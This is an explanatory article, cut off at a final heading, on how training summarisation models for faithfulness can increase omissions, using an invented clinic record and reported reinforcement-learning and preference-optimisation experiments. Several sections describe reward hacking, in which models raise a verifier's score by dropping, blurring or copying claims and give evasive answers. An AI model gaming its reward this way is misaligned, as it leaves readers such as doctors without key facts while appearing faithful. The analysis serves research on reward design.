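# Omission in summarisation models trained for faithfulness

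## Faithfulness, coverage and omission in summaries

In automatic summarisation, a computer program produces a shorter version of a source, which may be a document, a conversation or a set of passages. Most summarisers today are large language models, which write new sentences instead of copying them from the source. These models sometimes add statements that the source does not support, and developers have put much effort into training them not to. A summary can also fail by omitting something its reader needed, and training against unsupported statements can make such omissions more common.

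### An example with eight key facts

This invented record of a clinic visit will serve as a source:

> Ms Hale, 61, arrived late because of roadworks. She had had a cough and a fever for four days. The doctor listened to her chest and diagnosed a chest infection. Ms Hale is allergic to penicillin, which once gave her hives. The doctor prescribed doxycycline, 100 mg a day for seven days. Her blood pressure was 104/66. The doctor told her to halve her dose of ramipril, a blood-pressure tablet, if the upper number falls below 100 at home. She will have a blood test on Friday and come back in two weeks. She talked about her daughter's wedding.

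A doctor taking over Ms Hale's care would want eight things from it: the symptoms, the diagnosis, the penicillin allergy, the doxycycline prescription, the blood pressure, the ramipril instruction with its condition, the blood test and the return visit. A good summary for that doctor might run:

> Ms Hale has had a cough and a fever for four days, and the doctor diagnosed a chest infection. She is allergic to penicillin. She will take doxycycline, 100 mg a day for seven days. Her blood pressure was 104/66; if the upper number falls below 100 at home, she is to halve her ramipril. She has a blood test on Friday and a return visit in two weeks.

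Two variants of this text have different faults. The "X-ray summary" adds "which an X-ray confirmed" after "chest infection", although the record mentions no X-ray. The "no-allergy summary" omits the sentence about penicillin but is otherwise identical to the good summary.

A claim is a single checkable statement in a summary. A key fact is a single piece of information in the source that a good summary should contain. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports the summary's claims, and a claim that the source contradicts or fails to support is a hallucination. Coverage is the share of key facts that the summary conveys, and each key fact it leaves out is an omission.

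| Summary | Supported claims | Faithfulness | Key facts conveyed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 8 of 8 | 100% | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| X-ray | 8 of 9 | 89% | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| No-allergy | 7 of 7 | 100% | 7 of 8 | 87.5% |

In information retrieval terms, faithfulness is a form of precision (how much of the output is right) and coverage is a form of recall (how much of what belongs in the output is there). Faithfulness is measured over the claims in the summary, and coverage over the key facts in the source. A missing sentence makes no claim, so it cannot lower faithfulness. Some errors lower both scores. If the good summary gave the doxycycline course as ten days, it would contain one false claim and also fail to convey the prescription, scoring 7 of 8 on both measures. Simple coverage also weights all key facts equally, so the missing allergy lowers coverage by 12.5 points, the same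 as a missing blood test would.

Researchers score summaries in different units. In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) define a key fact as a concise sentence that conveys one key piece of information. Like many papers, theirs calls coverage "completeness". Their finest-grained scoring measures faithfulness by the sentence, which lowers the X-ray summary's score to 80%, because four of its five sentences are faithful.

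A hallucination can be true. Ms Hale may have had an X-ray, but the record does not support the claim. *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024) has a separate error category for information that annotators cannot find in the source but can confirm with an internet search.

The word "coverage" has a second meaning in this literature. Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, used it for the proportion of a summary's words that belong to fragments shared with the article. A ten-word summary that takes seven words from its source scores 0.7. This measure is better called extractive overlap, since it measures copying. If the summary of the clinic visit were the single sentence "She talked about her daughter's wedding", it would have an extractive overlap of 1.0 and convey none of the eight key facts. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually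 Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, report coverage in Grusky's sense, so a rise in that column means only that a larger share of the summaries' words comes from their sources.

### Compression and omission

Even the good summary leaves out the roadworks, the hives and the wedding. Few readers would object to losing the roadworks. Leaving out the hives is more debatable, because a specialist deciding whether the allergy is genuine would want to know what penicillin did to her. A receptionist who only books appointments needs only the last two of the eight key facts. Whether something counts as an omission therefore depends on the summary's purpose and on somebody's judgement of what matters for it. An evaluator can check a claim for hallucination using the summary and the source, but checking for omission also requires a list of what the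 summary should have contained.

One way to decide what a summary should contain is to use a summary that a person wrote as the reference. In *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization*, Zou, Song and colleagues (2022) define omission as content that appears in this reference but is missing from the machine's summary. In their main example, two friends, Adam and Karen, discuss a third, May. In the reference, Adam and Karen worry that May suffers from depression, and Karen will ask a friend who is a psychologist for advice. In the machine's version, May is depressed, Karen suggested a specialist, May refused, and Karen will call her friend. Zou and colleagues count Adam, the worry and the friend's profession as three omissions. But the machine's version also includes May's refusal to see a specialist, which the reference lacks, so the human summary would have an omission if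 the machine's were used as the reference.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, instead built lists of key facts by domain. For most domains, they read human summaries to find what such texts usually report, such as decisions and proposals for a meeting or findings and treatments for a medical article. GPT-4o then drew candidate facts from each source, and three models voted on which to keep. Summaries by three leading commercial models of 2024 included on average 52.5% of the key facts in English documents. This figure depends on the length of the list as well as on the models, so a stricter vote would have changed it even if the summaries had stayed the same.

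*FABLES* (2024) relied on readers to identify omissions in summaries of whole novels. It sorted their complaints about content that "should have been included" into missing characters, events, attributes, relations and themes.

Checking a summary against a fixed list still requires judgement. *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023) describes a patient with "dizziness and light-headedness" whose summary mentions only light-headedness. GPT-4 and two annotators judged the fact absent, while a third annotator judged it partly included. On another fact, about the highs and lows of a patient's depression, one annotator answered yes, two answered partially, and GPT-4 answered no.

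Treating every missing detail as a fault can penalise accurate summaries. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. It was trained to treat texts as equivalent only when they kept all the source's facts. One football summary had no fault except being shorter than its article, and experts gave it 5 out of 5 for consistency. The model scored its similarity to the article at only 0.45, while the model it was built from had scored it at 0.91.

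### Dropped qualifiers

Cutting words from a sentence can weaken or strengthen its claim. "She took the tablet with food" implies "she took the tablet", so the shorter sentence is safe. "Halve the dose if the reading falls below 100" does not imply "halve the dose". If a summary of Ms Hale's visit included only "halve the dose", the missing condition would be an omission and the remaining instruction a hallucination. "The doctor gave her instructions for halving her ramipril" is a harder case. The record supports every word, but a reader could still conclude that she should halve the dose today.

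Science summaries often have this problem. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, discuss a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide in young people with type 2 diabetes. According to its abstract, either of two weekly doses improved blood-sugar control more than placebo over 26 weeks, with no effect on body-mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B reduced this to the claim that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the dose, the comparison with placebo and the time limit. A strict checker would reject the summary as broader than the finding, but a lenient one could accept "effective" because the drug did work in the trial.

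Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models, the newest from early 2025, with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt, while Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Asking for accuracy in the prompt roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. However, Peters and Chin-Yee counted a change from past to present tense as a broadening, and they did not check whether the evidence justified the wider statement. The percentages therefore measure how often summaries departed from the source's wording of its scope, and many of those departures would not mislead a reader.

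Context can disappear in the same way. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) gives the example of a conference speaker who describes a hypothetical cyberattack on the power grid and stresses that it is not a prediction. The summary reports that an expert warned of millions without power. The paper classes this as ambiguous and labels it "decontextualization". The machine's summary of Adam and Karen's conversation has a similar flaw, because it leaves out their worry and so presents May's depression as an established fact.

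A summary can mislead readers even when every sentence is copied word for word from the source and is therefore supported by it. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) collects examples, including one that could leave readers believing that football players and wrestlers had won a steak-eating contest.

Annotation guidelines differ on whether omissions count against faithfulness. *Averaging Bias* (2026) uses a prompt that presents one summary sentence at a time and accepts it if the source supports every factual claim in it. An evaluator who sees only that sentence cannot tell that the summary leaves out the penicillin allergy. Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, tell annotators that a faithful text should not "omit crucial information", and reserve the top faithfulness score for summaries that cover all important aspects. The no-allergy summary would score 100% under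 the first rule and lose marks under the second. A reported gain in "faithfulness" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule the evaluators followed.

*A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2023) counts some omissions as errors. Six clinicians examined the conditions, drugs and actions in 29 machine-written hospital summaries. They could mark an item as incorrect, as absent from the notes, or as having "missing details", meaning that the summary mentioned the item but left out details in a way that could mislead. They found missing details in 3% of items and judged 37% of these cases critical to the patient's care. They found incorrect details in 11% of items and judged 57% of these critical. Because the clinicians labelled only items that appeared in the summary, the 3% does not include items left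 out entirely, such as an allergy that the summary never mentioned.

### How developers train for faithfulness

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training changes those probabilities.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model sources with reference summaries and raise the probability of the references' tokens. The model also learns the references' faults. XSum, a popular collection of BBC articles, uses each article's opening sentence as the summary of the rest. That sentence often contains information that the rest of the article doesn't. Roit and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 20% of XSum's references followed from their articles.

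Developers can filter such data before training. Roit and colleagues used a verifier, a model that judges whether a source supports a text, and discarded every training pair it rejected. This left 60% of XSum, far more than the human figure would suggest, so the verifier probably let many unsupported summaries through. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, also used the bad examples. They had GPT-4o mark the unsupported words in summaries by four models, and trained the model to imitate the summaries without marks. In the most effective of the three methods they tried, each marked token added a penalty of −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. This penalty grows steeply as p approaches 1.

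Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of summaries of the same source. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the chosen summary more likely relative to the rejected one. Song and colleagues scored summaries by 13 models and accepted one as "chosen" if it reached 80%, pairing it with a "rejected" one that scored at least 20 points lower. The pairs therefore depend on what the score measures. If it measured only sentence-level faithfulness, the no-allergy summary (100%) would be chosen over the X-ray summary (80%). Song and colleagues' default score averages faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, which is the share of sentences that convey a key fact. The two summaries then score about 96% and 93%, too close to form a pair.

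Reinforcement learning dispenses with fixed examples. The model writes a summary, a verifier scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Roit and colleagues took their verifier from research on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the summary followed from the article. They anticipated reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without delivering what the reward was meant to measure, here by copying heavily or conveying less. As a brake they added a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model's probabilities. The combined reward for each token was

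(1 − α) × verifier reward + α × log(starting model's probability ÷ current model's probability),

with the verifier's part arriving only at the end of the summary. They tried α at 0.1 and 0.2; a larger value holds the model closer to its starting point.

Many newer systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). As *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) describes it, the model produces several outputs for one prompt. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an output shares that advantage. *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) combines GRPO with a KL penalty.

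Suppose a group consists of the three clinic summaries, and the verifier gives 1 to a summary with no unsupported claim and 0 to any other. The X-ray summary receives 0 and the other two receive 1, so the average reward is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47. The X-ray summary's advantage is about −1.4, while the good summary and the no-allergy summary each have an advantage of about +0.7.

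## Why a reward for faithfulness can favour saying less

In the GRPO example, the good summary and the no-allergy summary both earned a reward of 1, so training reinforced them equally. A reward for faithfulness alone does not favour keeping the sentence about penicillin. It can even favour omitting it, because leaving out a claim removes the risk that the claim will fail the verifier's check.

Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts a claim if the model includes it. It falls below 1 for two reasons: the model may state the fact wrongly, and the verifier may reject a claim that the source supports. These invented values for six of Ms Hale's eight key facts will serve for the calculations:

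- symptoms, 0.99
- diagnosis, 0.98
- return visit, 0.97
- penicillin allergy, 0.95
- doxycycline, with dose and duration, 0.85
- ramipril instruction, with its condition, 0.70

The calculations treat the claims as independent. They compare expected rewards, meaning the average over many attempts, because reinforcement learning raises this average.

### All-or-nothing rewards

Some developers reward a text only if the verifier finds no fault in it. The expected reward is then the probability that every claim passes, which is the product of the p values. Each extra claim lowers this product because its p is below 1, and a summary with no claims would always pass. If each claim has a p of 0.95, ten claims all pass 60% of the time and five all pass 77% of the time. The six clinic claims all pass 53% of the time, or 76% if the model drops the ramipril instruction.

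Whether errors are independent changes the size of this effect but not its direction. If errors cluster, all ten claims will pass more than 60% of the time, but they still cannot all pass more often than the first five do.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a reward for long answers to questions, some of them about a supplied document, alongside small penalties for bad formatting and thin content. In its evaluation, a refusal that makes no claims counts as correct. The paper describes a common failure in which the model learns an "evasive strategy" of brief or uninformative answers. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) covers closed-book question answering, where the model has no source to consult. Its reward is 1 unless the answer contradicts web pages retrieved for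 checking, so "I don't know" earns full marks. A summariser can also earn full marks under this kind of reward by writing only "Ms Hale saw the doctor."

### The share of claims that pass

A less strict reward is the share of claims that the verifier accepts. If a summary's n claims have a mean acceptance probability of m, adding a claim with acceptance probability p changes the expected share from m to m + (p − m)/(n + 1). The new claim therefore raises the expected reward only if p is above m.

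The six clinic claims have a mean of 0.907. Dropping the ramipril instruction raises the mean to 0.948, and dropping the doxycycline prescription as well raises it to 0.973. Dropping the allergy, the return visit and the diagnosis in turn raises it further, to 0.99 when only the symptoms remain.

If all claims have the same p, length does not change the expected share of correct claims, which at p = 0.95 is 95% for one claim or fifty. Length does change the chance of a perfect score, which is 95% for one claim and about 8% for fifty. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) explain shortening in these terms in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They argue that a model can produce one correct fact much more easily than a detailed answer with 50 facts and no errors, although both would have perfect precision. Shortening raises the expected average score, however, only when the model can keep the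 claims with a higher p and drop the others.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, show how much such selection can achieve in closed-book answers. They checked each step of a model's reasoning against web search results and labelled it by reliability. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answers, removing or toning down whatever came from unreliable steps and adding nothing new. This editing raised the average share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8% in 1,000 sampled answers.

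Precision, the share of claims that are supported, is undefined for a text with no claims, so developers have to choose a score for it. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained models with five published methods and gave such texts a score of 0. One method produced a model that averaged only 0.1 claims per reply to general instructions. Its precision was 0.10 under this rule, and 0.78 when Amatya and colleagues excluded the replies without claims.

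Chen, Kulikov and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. As Amatya and colleagues point out, this favours the longer of two texts with equal precision. At a p of 0.95, one claim has an expected score of 0.48 and ten claims have 0.86. A further claim raises the expected score whenever its p exceeds the current score, which is lower than the mean p. In the clinic example, the best summary under this rule has five claims and omits only the ramipril instruction. The effect fades with length, because dividing by 41 instead of 40 hardly changes a score.

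### Points and penalties

A third kind of reward gives one point for each supported claim and takes away L points for each unsupported one. Including a claim changes the expected total by p − L(1 − p), which is positive only if

p > L/(1 + L).

This inclusion threshold is 0.5 when L is 1, 0.75 when L is 3 and 0.9 when L is 9. Unlike the share, the rule applies to each claim separately. With L at 9, including the allergy raises the score by half a point on average, while including the doxycycline prescription lowers it by half a point and including the ramipril instruction lowers it by two.

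The table applies the four rewards to the clinic claims, dropping the least certain claim first.

| Claims kept | All-or-nothing | Share accepted | Share with one added to the total | +1 or −9 per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.907 | 0.777 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.948 | **0.790** | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.973 | 0.778 | **2.9** |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.980 | 0.735 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.985 | 0.657 | 1.7 |
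| 1 | 0.99 | **0.990** | 0.495 | 0.9 |
| 0 | **1.00** | undefined | 0 | 0 |

The highest value in every column occurs at fewer than six claims, but the number of claims at which it occurs ranges from zero to five. How a developer turns verdicts into a reward therefore matters as much as the decision to reward faithfulness.

The same threshold explains the opposite fault, guessing when unsure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Here L is 0, so the threshold is 0, and any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". A summariser rewarded only for the key facts it conveys would likewise score best by stating a dose it was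 unsure of.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated level t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes. Substituting that penalty for L makes the inclusion threshold t. A reward for abstaining shifts the threshold in a similar way. One method that Amatya and colleagues reproduced gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds two thirds. Wang and colleagues' reward for short answers gives 1, 0.1 and 0 for the same three outcomes, so the threshold is 0.1. In experiments with several models, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that adjusting the reward for abstention directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

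These thresholds describe the best policy, which a trained model may not follow. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) lists what a model needs to benefit from a stated threshold: a way to abstain, a usable estimate of its probability of being correct, and a comparison between that estimate and the threshold. A summariser can always abstain by leaving a sentence out. Reinforcement learning does not require it to calculate p explicitly, but it must be able to tell weak claims from strong ones to drop only the weak ones. A model that cannot do this still gains from indiscriminate shortening under an all-or-nothing reward, but not when the reward is the share of claims accepted.

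### Importance and precision

So far every supported claim has earned the same reward. Let v be the number of points for a particular claim when the source supports it, with L still the penalty when it does not. The claim is now worth including if

p > L/(v + L).

With L at 9, the ramipril instruction is worth including only if its v is at least about 3.9. If its v is 5, the threshold for p falls to 0.64, and the instruction's p of 0.70 is high enough. For a trivial detail with a v of 0.2, the threshold is 0.98. A reward that ignores importance applies the same threshold to both details.

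A more important fact is not always more worth including, because an error about it may also do more harm. A wrong instruction about ramipril, for example, could do more harm than a wrong date for the return visit. If the penalty grows in proportion to v, the two effects cancel and the threshold returns to L/(1 + L). Weighting by importance protects a claim from omission only if the harm of leaving the fact out, relative to the harm of getting it wrong, is greater than it is for other facts.

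A model can also state a fact less precisely. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) compares a selector that keeps or deletes each claim with one that can also replace it with a coarser version. "The doctor prescribed an antibiotic" follows from the full doxycycline prescription, so it is at least as likely to be true. If its p is 0.99 and L is 9, it adds 0.9 points on average, while the full prescription subtracts 0.5 and deletion leaves the total unchanged. Even if the vaguer claim were worth only 0.4 points when supported, it would still add 0.3 on average. The reader learns that the doctor prescribed an antibiotic, but the key fact, with its dose and duration, is missing. A reward can therefore increase omission without reducing the number of sentences.

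### How far the KL penalty holds the model back

The starting model normally writes fuller summaries, so a KL penalty works against the reward's pressure towards brevity. For the reward that Roit and colleagues used, the best balance between the two pressures has an exact solution. Write s for the probability that the verifier accepts a summary, π₀ for the starting model's probability of writing it, and π for the trained model's. Over whole summaries, training maximises

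(1 − α) × expected log s − α × KL(π from π₀),

where the KL term is the expected value of log(π/π₀). Let k = (1 − α)/α. Dividing by α turns the objective into the expected value of k log s − log(π/π₀). This equals a constant minus the KL divergence between π and a distribution proportional to π₀ × sᵏ. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the maximum is at

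π proportional to π₀ × sᵏ.

The exponent k is 4 at an α of 0.2 and 9 at an α of 0.1, the two values that Roit and colleagues tried. For example, a starting model might write a full summary with probability 0.8 and a short one with probability 0.2, and the verifier might accept the full one with probability 0.80 and the short one with probability 0.98. The penalty then slows the move towards short summaries but doesn't reverse it. At an α of 0.2, the short summary's probability rises from 20% to 36%. At 0.1, it rises to 61%, which makes the short summary the usual output.

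Under the formula, if claims are independent, training multiplies the odds of including each one by its own pᵏ, so the odds fall most for claims with the lowest p. Suppose a model starts by including each claim 80% of the time. With α at 0.1, it would still include a claim with a p of 0.99 in 79% of summaries, but a claim with a p of 0.70 in only 14%. With α at 0.2, it would include the claim with a p of 0.70 in 49%.

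A real training run may stop well short of this optimum, but Chen, Asai and colleagues found an effect in the same direction. With their all-or-nothing reward, a weak KL penalty led to overly short answers, while a stronger one preserved detail.

### Preference pairs

Preference optimisation can train a model to write shorter summaries without explicitly rewarding brevity. In the earlier example, the short summary passes the verifier 98% of the time and the full one 80%. Suppose a developer keeps a pair only when the verifier accepts one summary and rejects the other. Only the short summary passes in 19.6% of cases (0.98 × 0.20), and only the full one passes in 1.6% (0.02 × 0.80). The short summary is therefore preferred in 92% of the pairs the developer keeps.

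DPO's formula doesn't identify which feature made one text better than the other. If the chosen texts are usually both more faithful and shorter, the model can fit the training pairs better by learning either property. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues say DPO can produce much shorter answers because removing unsupported statements makes a text both more factual and shorter. They therefore accepted only pairs whose answers differed in length by about 10% or less.

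Matching the lengths of the chosen and rejected summaries removes the simplest cue, but it doesn't guarantee equal coverage, since a summary can reach the required length with vague or minor claims. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) control for more than length by making the rejected summary from the chosen one. They replace names and other entities with false ones, then paraphrase some sentences and add unsupported information, while keeping the style similar. The two summaries share most of their content, so a model can learn to prefer the chosen one without learning to prefer saying less. After this training, completeness ratings held roughly steady or rose for models of four sizes.

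### When the verifier is wrong

A model trained this way responds to the verifier's verdicts, whether or not they are right. Let q be the probability that the source really supports a claim, f the rate at which the verifier rejects supported claims and g the rate at which it accepts unsupported ones. Then

p = q(1 − f) + (1 − q)g.

The ten claims at 0.95 could all be true, since a verifier that wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims would fail 40% of summaries with ten supported claims. With f at 10% and g at 0, even a claim that is certainly true has a p of only 0.90. If L is 9, no claim clears the threshold, so the model gains nothing by stating any.

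Random errors are less harmful in the settings researchers have studied most. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors, many of them in mathematics and programming. In those fields the model usually submits one answer, and random errors multiply the average reward gap between correct and incorrect answers by 1 − f − g. Correct answers still earn more as long as this factor is positive. In summarisation, however, the model can also avoid wrongful rejection by omitting the claim. Random errors still don't bias the share of accepted claims as a guide to which claims to keep, because they shrink all differences in p by the same factor.

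Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the text. A model can learn to avoid text with that property. In one study they cite, a verifier without reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A comparable verifier for summaries would discourage true claims that are hard to check. These might include a conclusion drawn from several passages, or an instruction with an exception stated elsewhere.

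The evidence on factual claims is similar. Two of the reproduction study's authors labelled 300 claims that an automatic checker, VeriScore, had compared with web search results. Where both agreed on the label, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If a model learned to avoid the claims this checker rejects, roughly a third of the claims it avoided would be sound. These claims came from closed-book answers, and a verifier with access to the full source may do better.

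Such errors can arise by design. Wang and colleagues instruct their verifier to label a sentence unsupported unless it can find a "clear, indisputable excerpt". This catches inventions, but any claim that needs inference may also be labelled unsupported. Chen, Asai and colleagues reduce this risk by penalising only contradictions, so a true claim can pass without supporting evidence. That rule would be too lenient for a summariser. The X-ray summary would pass because the clinic record does not contradict the X-ray.

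### Where the argument can fail

These calculations hold p fixed, but training can raise it. If a model gets better at reading its source and p rises from 0.95 to 0.99 for each claim, ten claims will all pass 90% of the time, compared with 77% for five claims at the old p. The model can then keep its detail and still earn a higher reward.

A result from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues seems to contradict the simple prediction. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give closed-book answers, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning on precision alone, using the version with one added to the total. Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer, while unsupported ones fell from 22.1 to 10.1. However, an LLM judge preferred the new answers to the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons, and the researchers suspected that some of the added facts were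 less relevant. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the method with a tenth of the training, precision rose slightly but supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 per biography.

A model can also raise the share of supported claims by adding easy facts. Adding four trivial claims at 0.99 would raise the mean from 0.907 for the six clinic claims to 0.940, nearly as much as deleting the ramipril instruction. Coverage would not improve, because none of the four would be a key fact. The reward therefore favours claims that are easy to verify, which can make a summary longer as well as shorter.

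Whether training raises p or lowers the number of claims may also depend on which the model learns faster. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on short trivia questions, wrong answers fell sharply within the first 40 steps, but accuracy barely rose until the rate of wrong answers had levelled off. They conclude that the model learns to withhold wrong answers before it learns to give right ones. A short training run could therefore produce most of the increase in caution but little of the increase in accuracy. Summarisation may differ, since the model can take the facts from the source instead of having to learn them.

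How much a text loses when a claim is dropped depends on how likely the claim was to be true. When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained a model, its closed-book biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Most of the original claims were false, so the model could drop many of them and lose few correct ones. A summariser usually starts with a much larger share of its claims supported. If the clinic values of p reflected the model's errors alone, deleting the doxycycline and ramipril claims would remove on average 1.55 true claims and 0.45 false ones.

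The mathematics predicts that the model will drop claims with a low p, but it doesn't determine whether those claims matter to the reader. That depends on whether difficulty and importance are related. In the clinic example they are, because doses and conditions are easy to get wrong and a doctor needs them. Dropping the two weakest claims there lowers coverage from 75% to 50%. If those two claims had been about the roadworks and the wedding instead, coverage would not have changed.

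## Reinforcement learning experiments with a faithfulness verifier

Two studies test the prediction by training models on a verifier's verdicts and recording how the text changed. Roit and colleagues (2023) used one-sentence news summaries. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions in several sentences from passages retrieved by a search system. This is not summarisation, but the passages limit what the model may state just as a source limits a summary.

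### Shorter news summaries

Roit and colleagues first fine-tuned T5, a family of language models from Google, on XSum's reference sentences. They then trained the models for 20,000 steps using reinforcement learning with the entailment reward and the KL penalty, which required only the articles. The verifier and the largest summariser each had 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained two versions of that summariser, one with a light penalty (α = 0.1) and one with a stronger penalty (α = 0.2). The version with the lighter penalty also sampled its summaries at a higher temperature, which makes the choice of words more random.

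| Training of the largest model | Accepted by the verifier | Second checker's score | Extractive overlap | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 63.9% | 41.1 | 68.9% | 21.7 |
| Fine-tuning on filtered data | 74.5% | 43.0 | 69.2% | 20.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, stronger penalty | 83.2% | 48.4 | 72.1% | 20.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, light penalty | 94.7% | 54.8 | 75.0% | 17.7 |

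The verifier that provided the reward also produced the figures in the first column, so part of that rise could be reward hacking. However, the second checker was not used in training, and its score rose by a third under the light penalty. The summaries did become more faithful, but they also became 18% shorter. Copying explains little of the gain, since the average fragment shared with the article stayed about one word long.

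In further runs, Roit and colleagues varied the penalty and the temperature separately. Weaker penalties led to higher entailment and shorter summaries. They concluded that the model was learning to avoid inconsistencies by mentioning fewer details. The articles, the verifier and the starting model were the same throughout, so this pattern is good evidence that the reward caused the shortening.

The effect was much smaller where the starting model made fewer errors. The verifier accepted 94.1% of summaries of Reddit posts before reinforcement learning. Training raised this to 99.4% and shortened the summaries by only 4%, from 27.7 to 26.6 tokens. This fits the calculations in the previous section, in which the model gains most by dropping claims that are likely to fail. Reddit posts differ from news articles in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

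Roit and colleagues ran the stronger-penalty version with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters. Average summary length changed only slightly for the two larger models, but the smallest model collapsed and wrote summaries half as long as the references. The researchers suggest that larger models can satisfy the verifier and the penalty together more easily, and that a larger starting model gives uninformative summaries a lower probability, which makes the KL penalty a better safeguard. They did not test these explanations separately. The smallest model did not collapse in the run that appears in their main results, where its summaries shrank only from 20.5 to 17.7 tokens. They set the temperature to 0.3 for that run because training was unstable.

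### Details that disappeared

To see what the model was changing, Roit and colleagues compared the summaries that successive versions of it wrote for 200 articles during training. They selected 60 cases in which the verifier's verdict changed from one version to the next, mostly from rejection to acceptance.

In 27 of the 60 cases, the new summary left out a detail such as a place, a time or a cause. In 13, it replaced a specific description with a broader one. For example, two astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". Writing "an antibiotic" instead of doxycycline loses detail in the same way. The main claim changed in 16 cases, and in eight the model swapped one person or thing for another. Some summaries changed in more than one way.

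One of the omissions concerns a death at a water park. The earlier summary reported that two people had been arrested on suspicion of manslaughter after a three-year-old boy died. The later one still mentioned the arrests, but it left out the suspicion of manslaughter and gave the boy's age as four. The verifier accepted the later version, but the manslaughter detail may have been correct and the age the only error. Because the verifier gave one verdict on the whole sentence, the reward did not identify which detail caused the rejection. Training on such verdicts can remove a true detail along with a false one.

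All 60 cases came from the model with the stronger penalty, whose summaries were on average only about one and a half tokens shorter than before, so average length can change little even when many details are lost. The figure of 27 in 60 is not an omission rate, because Roit and colleagues looked only at summaries whose verdict had flipped and did not report how many of the lost details the articles supported.

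### Evidence that deletion improved the summaries

Some of the deleted material did not belong in the summaries, because the fine-tuned model had learned from XSum's reference sentences to add information that the articles lack. Roit and colleagues had three people rate each summary for 100 test articles. The raters found the reference sentences fully supported only 23.6% of the time and the fine-tuned model's summaries 27.3% of the time, so the model had to delete a great deal to become faithful. Light-penalty reinforcement learning raised its rate to 56.6%.

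The raters also thought the shorter summaries were better. The share that captured the article's main idea rose from 61.6% to 78.0%, compared with 62.6% for the references. The share that raters called concise rose from 35.0% to 61.0%, and almost all the summaries remained easy to understand. These results are strong evidence that the largest model did not raise its reward by writing empty sentences.

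The ratings are weaker evidence about omitted details because of how the questions were worded. Raters judged whether a summary captured the main idea, and the guidelines told them to answer no if errors had made that idea unrecoverable. Correcting a badly wrong summary could therefore raise this score without adding any information. The conciseness question asked whether a summary contained anything beyond the key information, so removing a secondary detail could only help the score. If the water-park summary lost a true statement about manslaughter, its main-idea rating might not change and its conciseness rating might improve.

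The verifier was also more lenient than the human raters. It accepted 94.7% of the light-penalty summaries, while people found only 56.6% fully supported. By majority vote, the raters rejected 39 of the 100, 28 of them for a small addition such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which was true but appeared nowhere in the article. The verifier had accepted most of these additions. Training had therefore removed details that the verifier rejected but left many that it wrongly accepted, so a shorter summary could still contain unsupported details.

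### Answers that copy or say little

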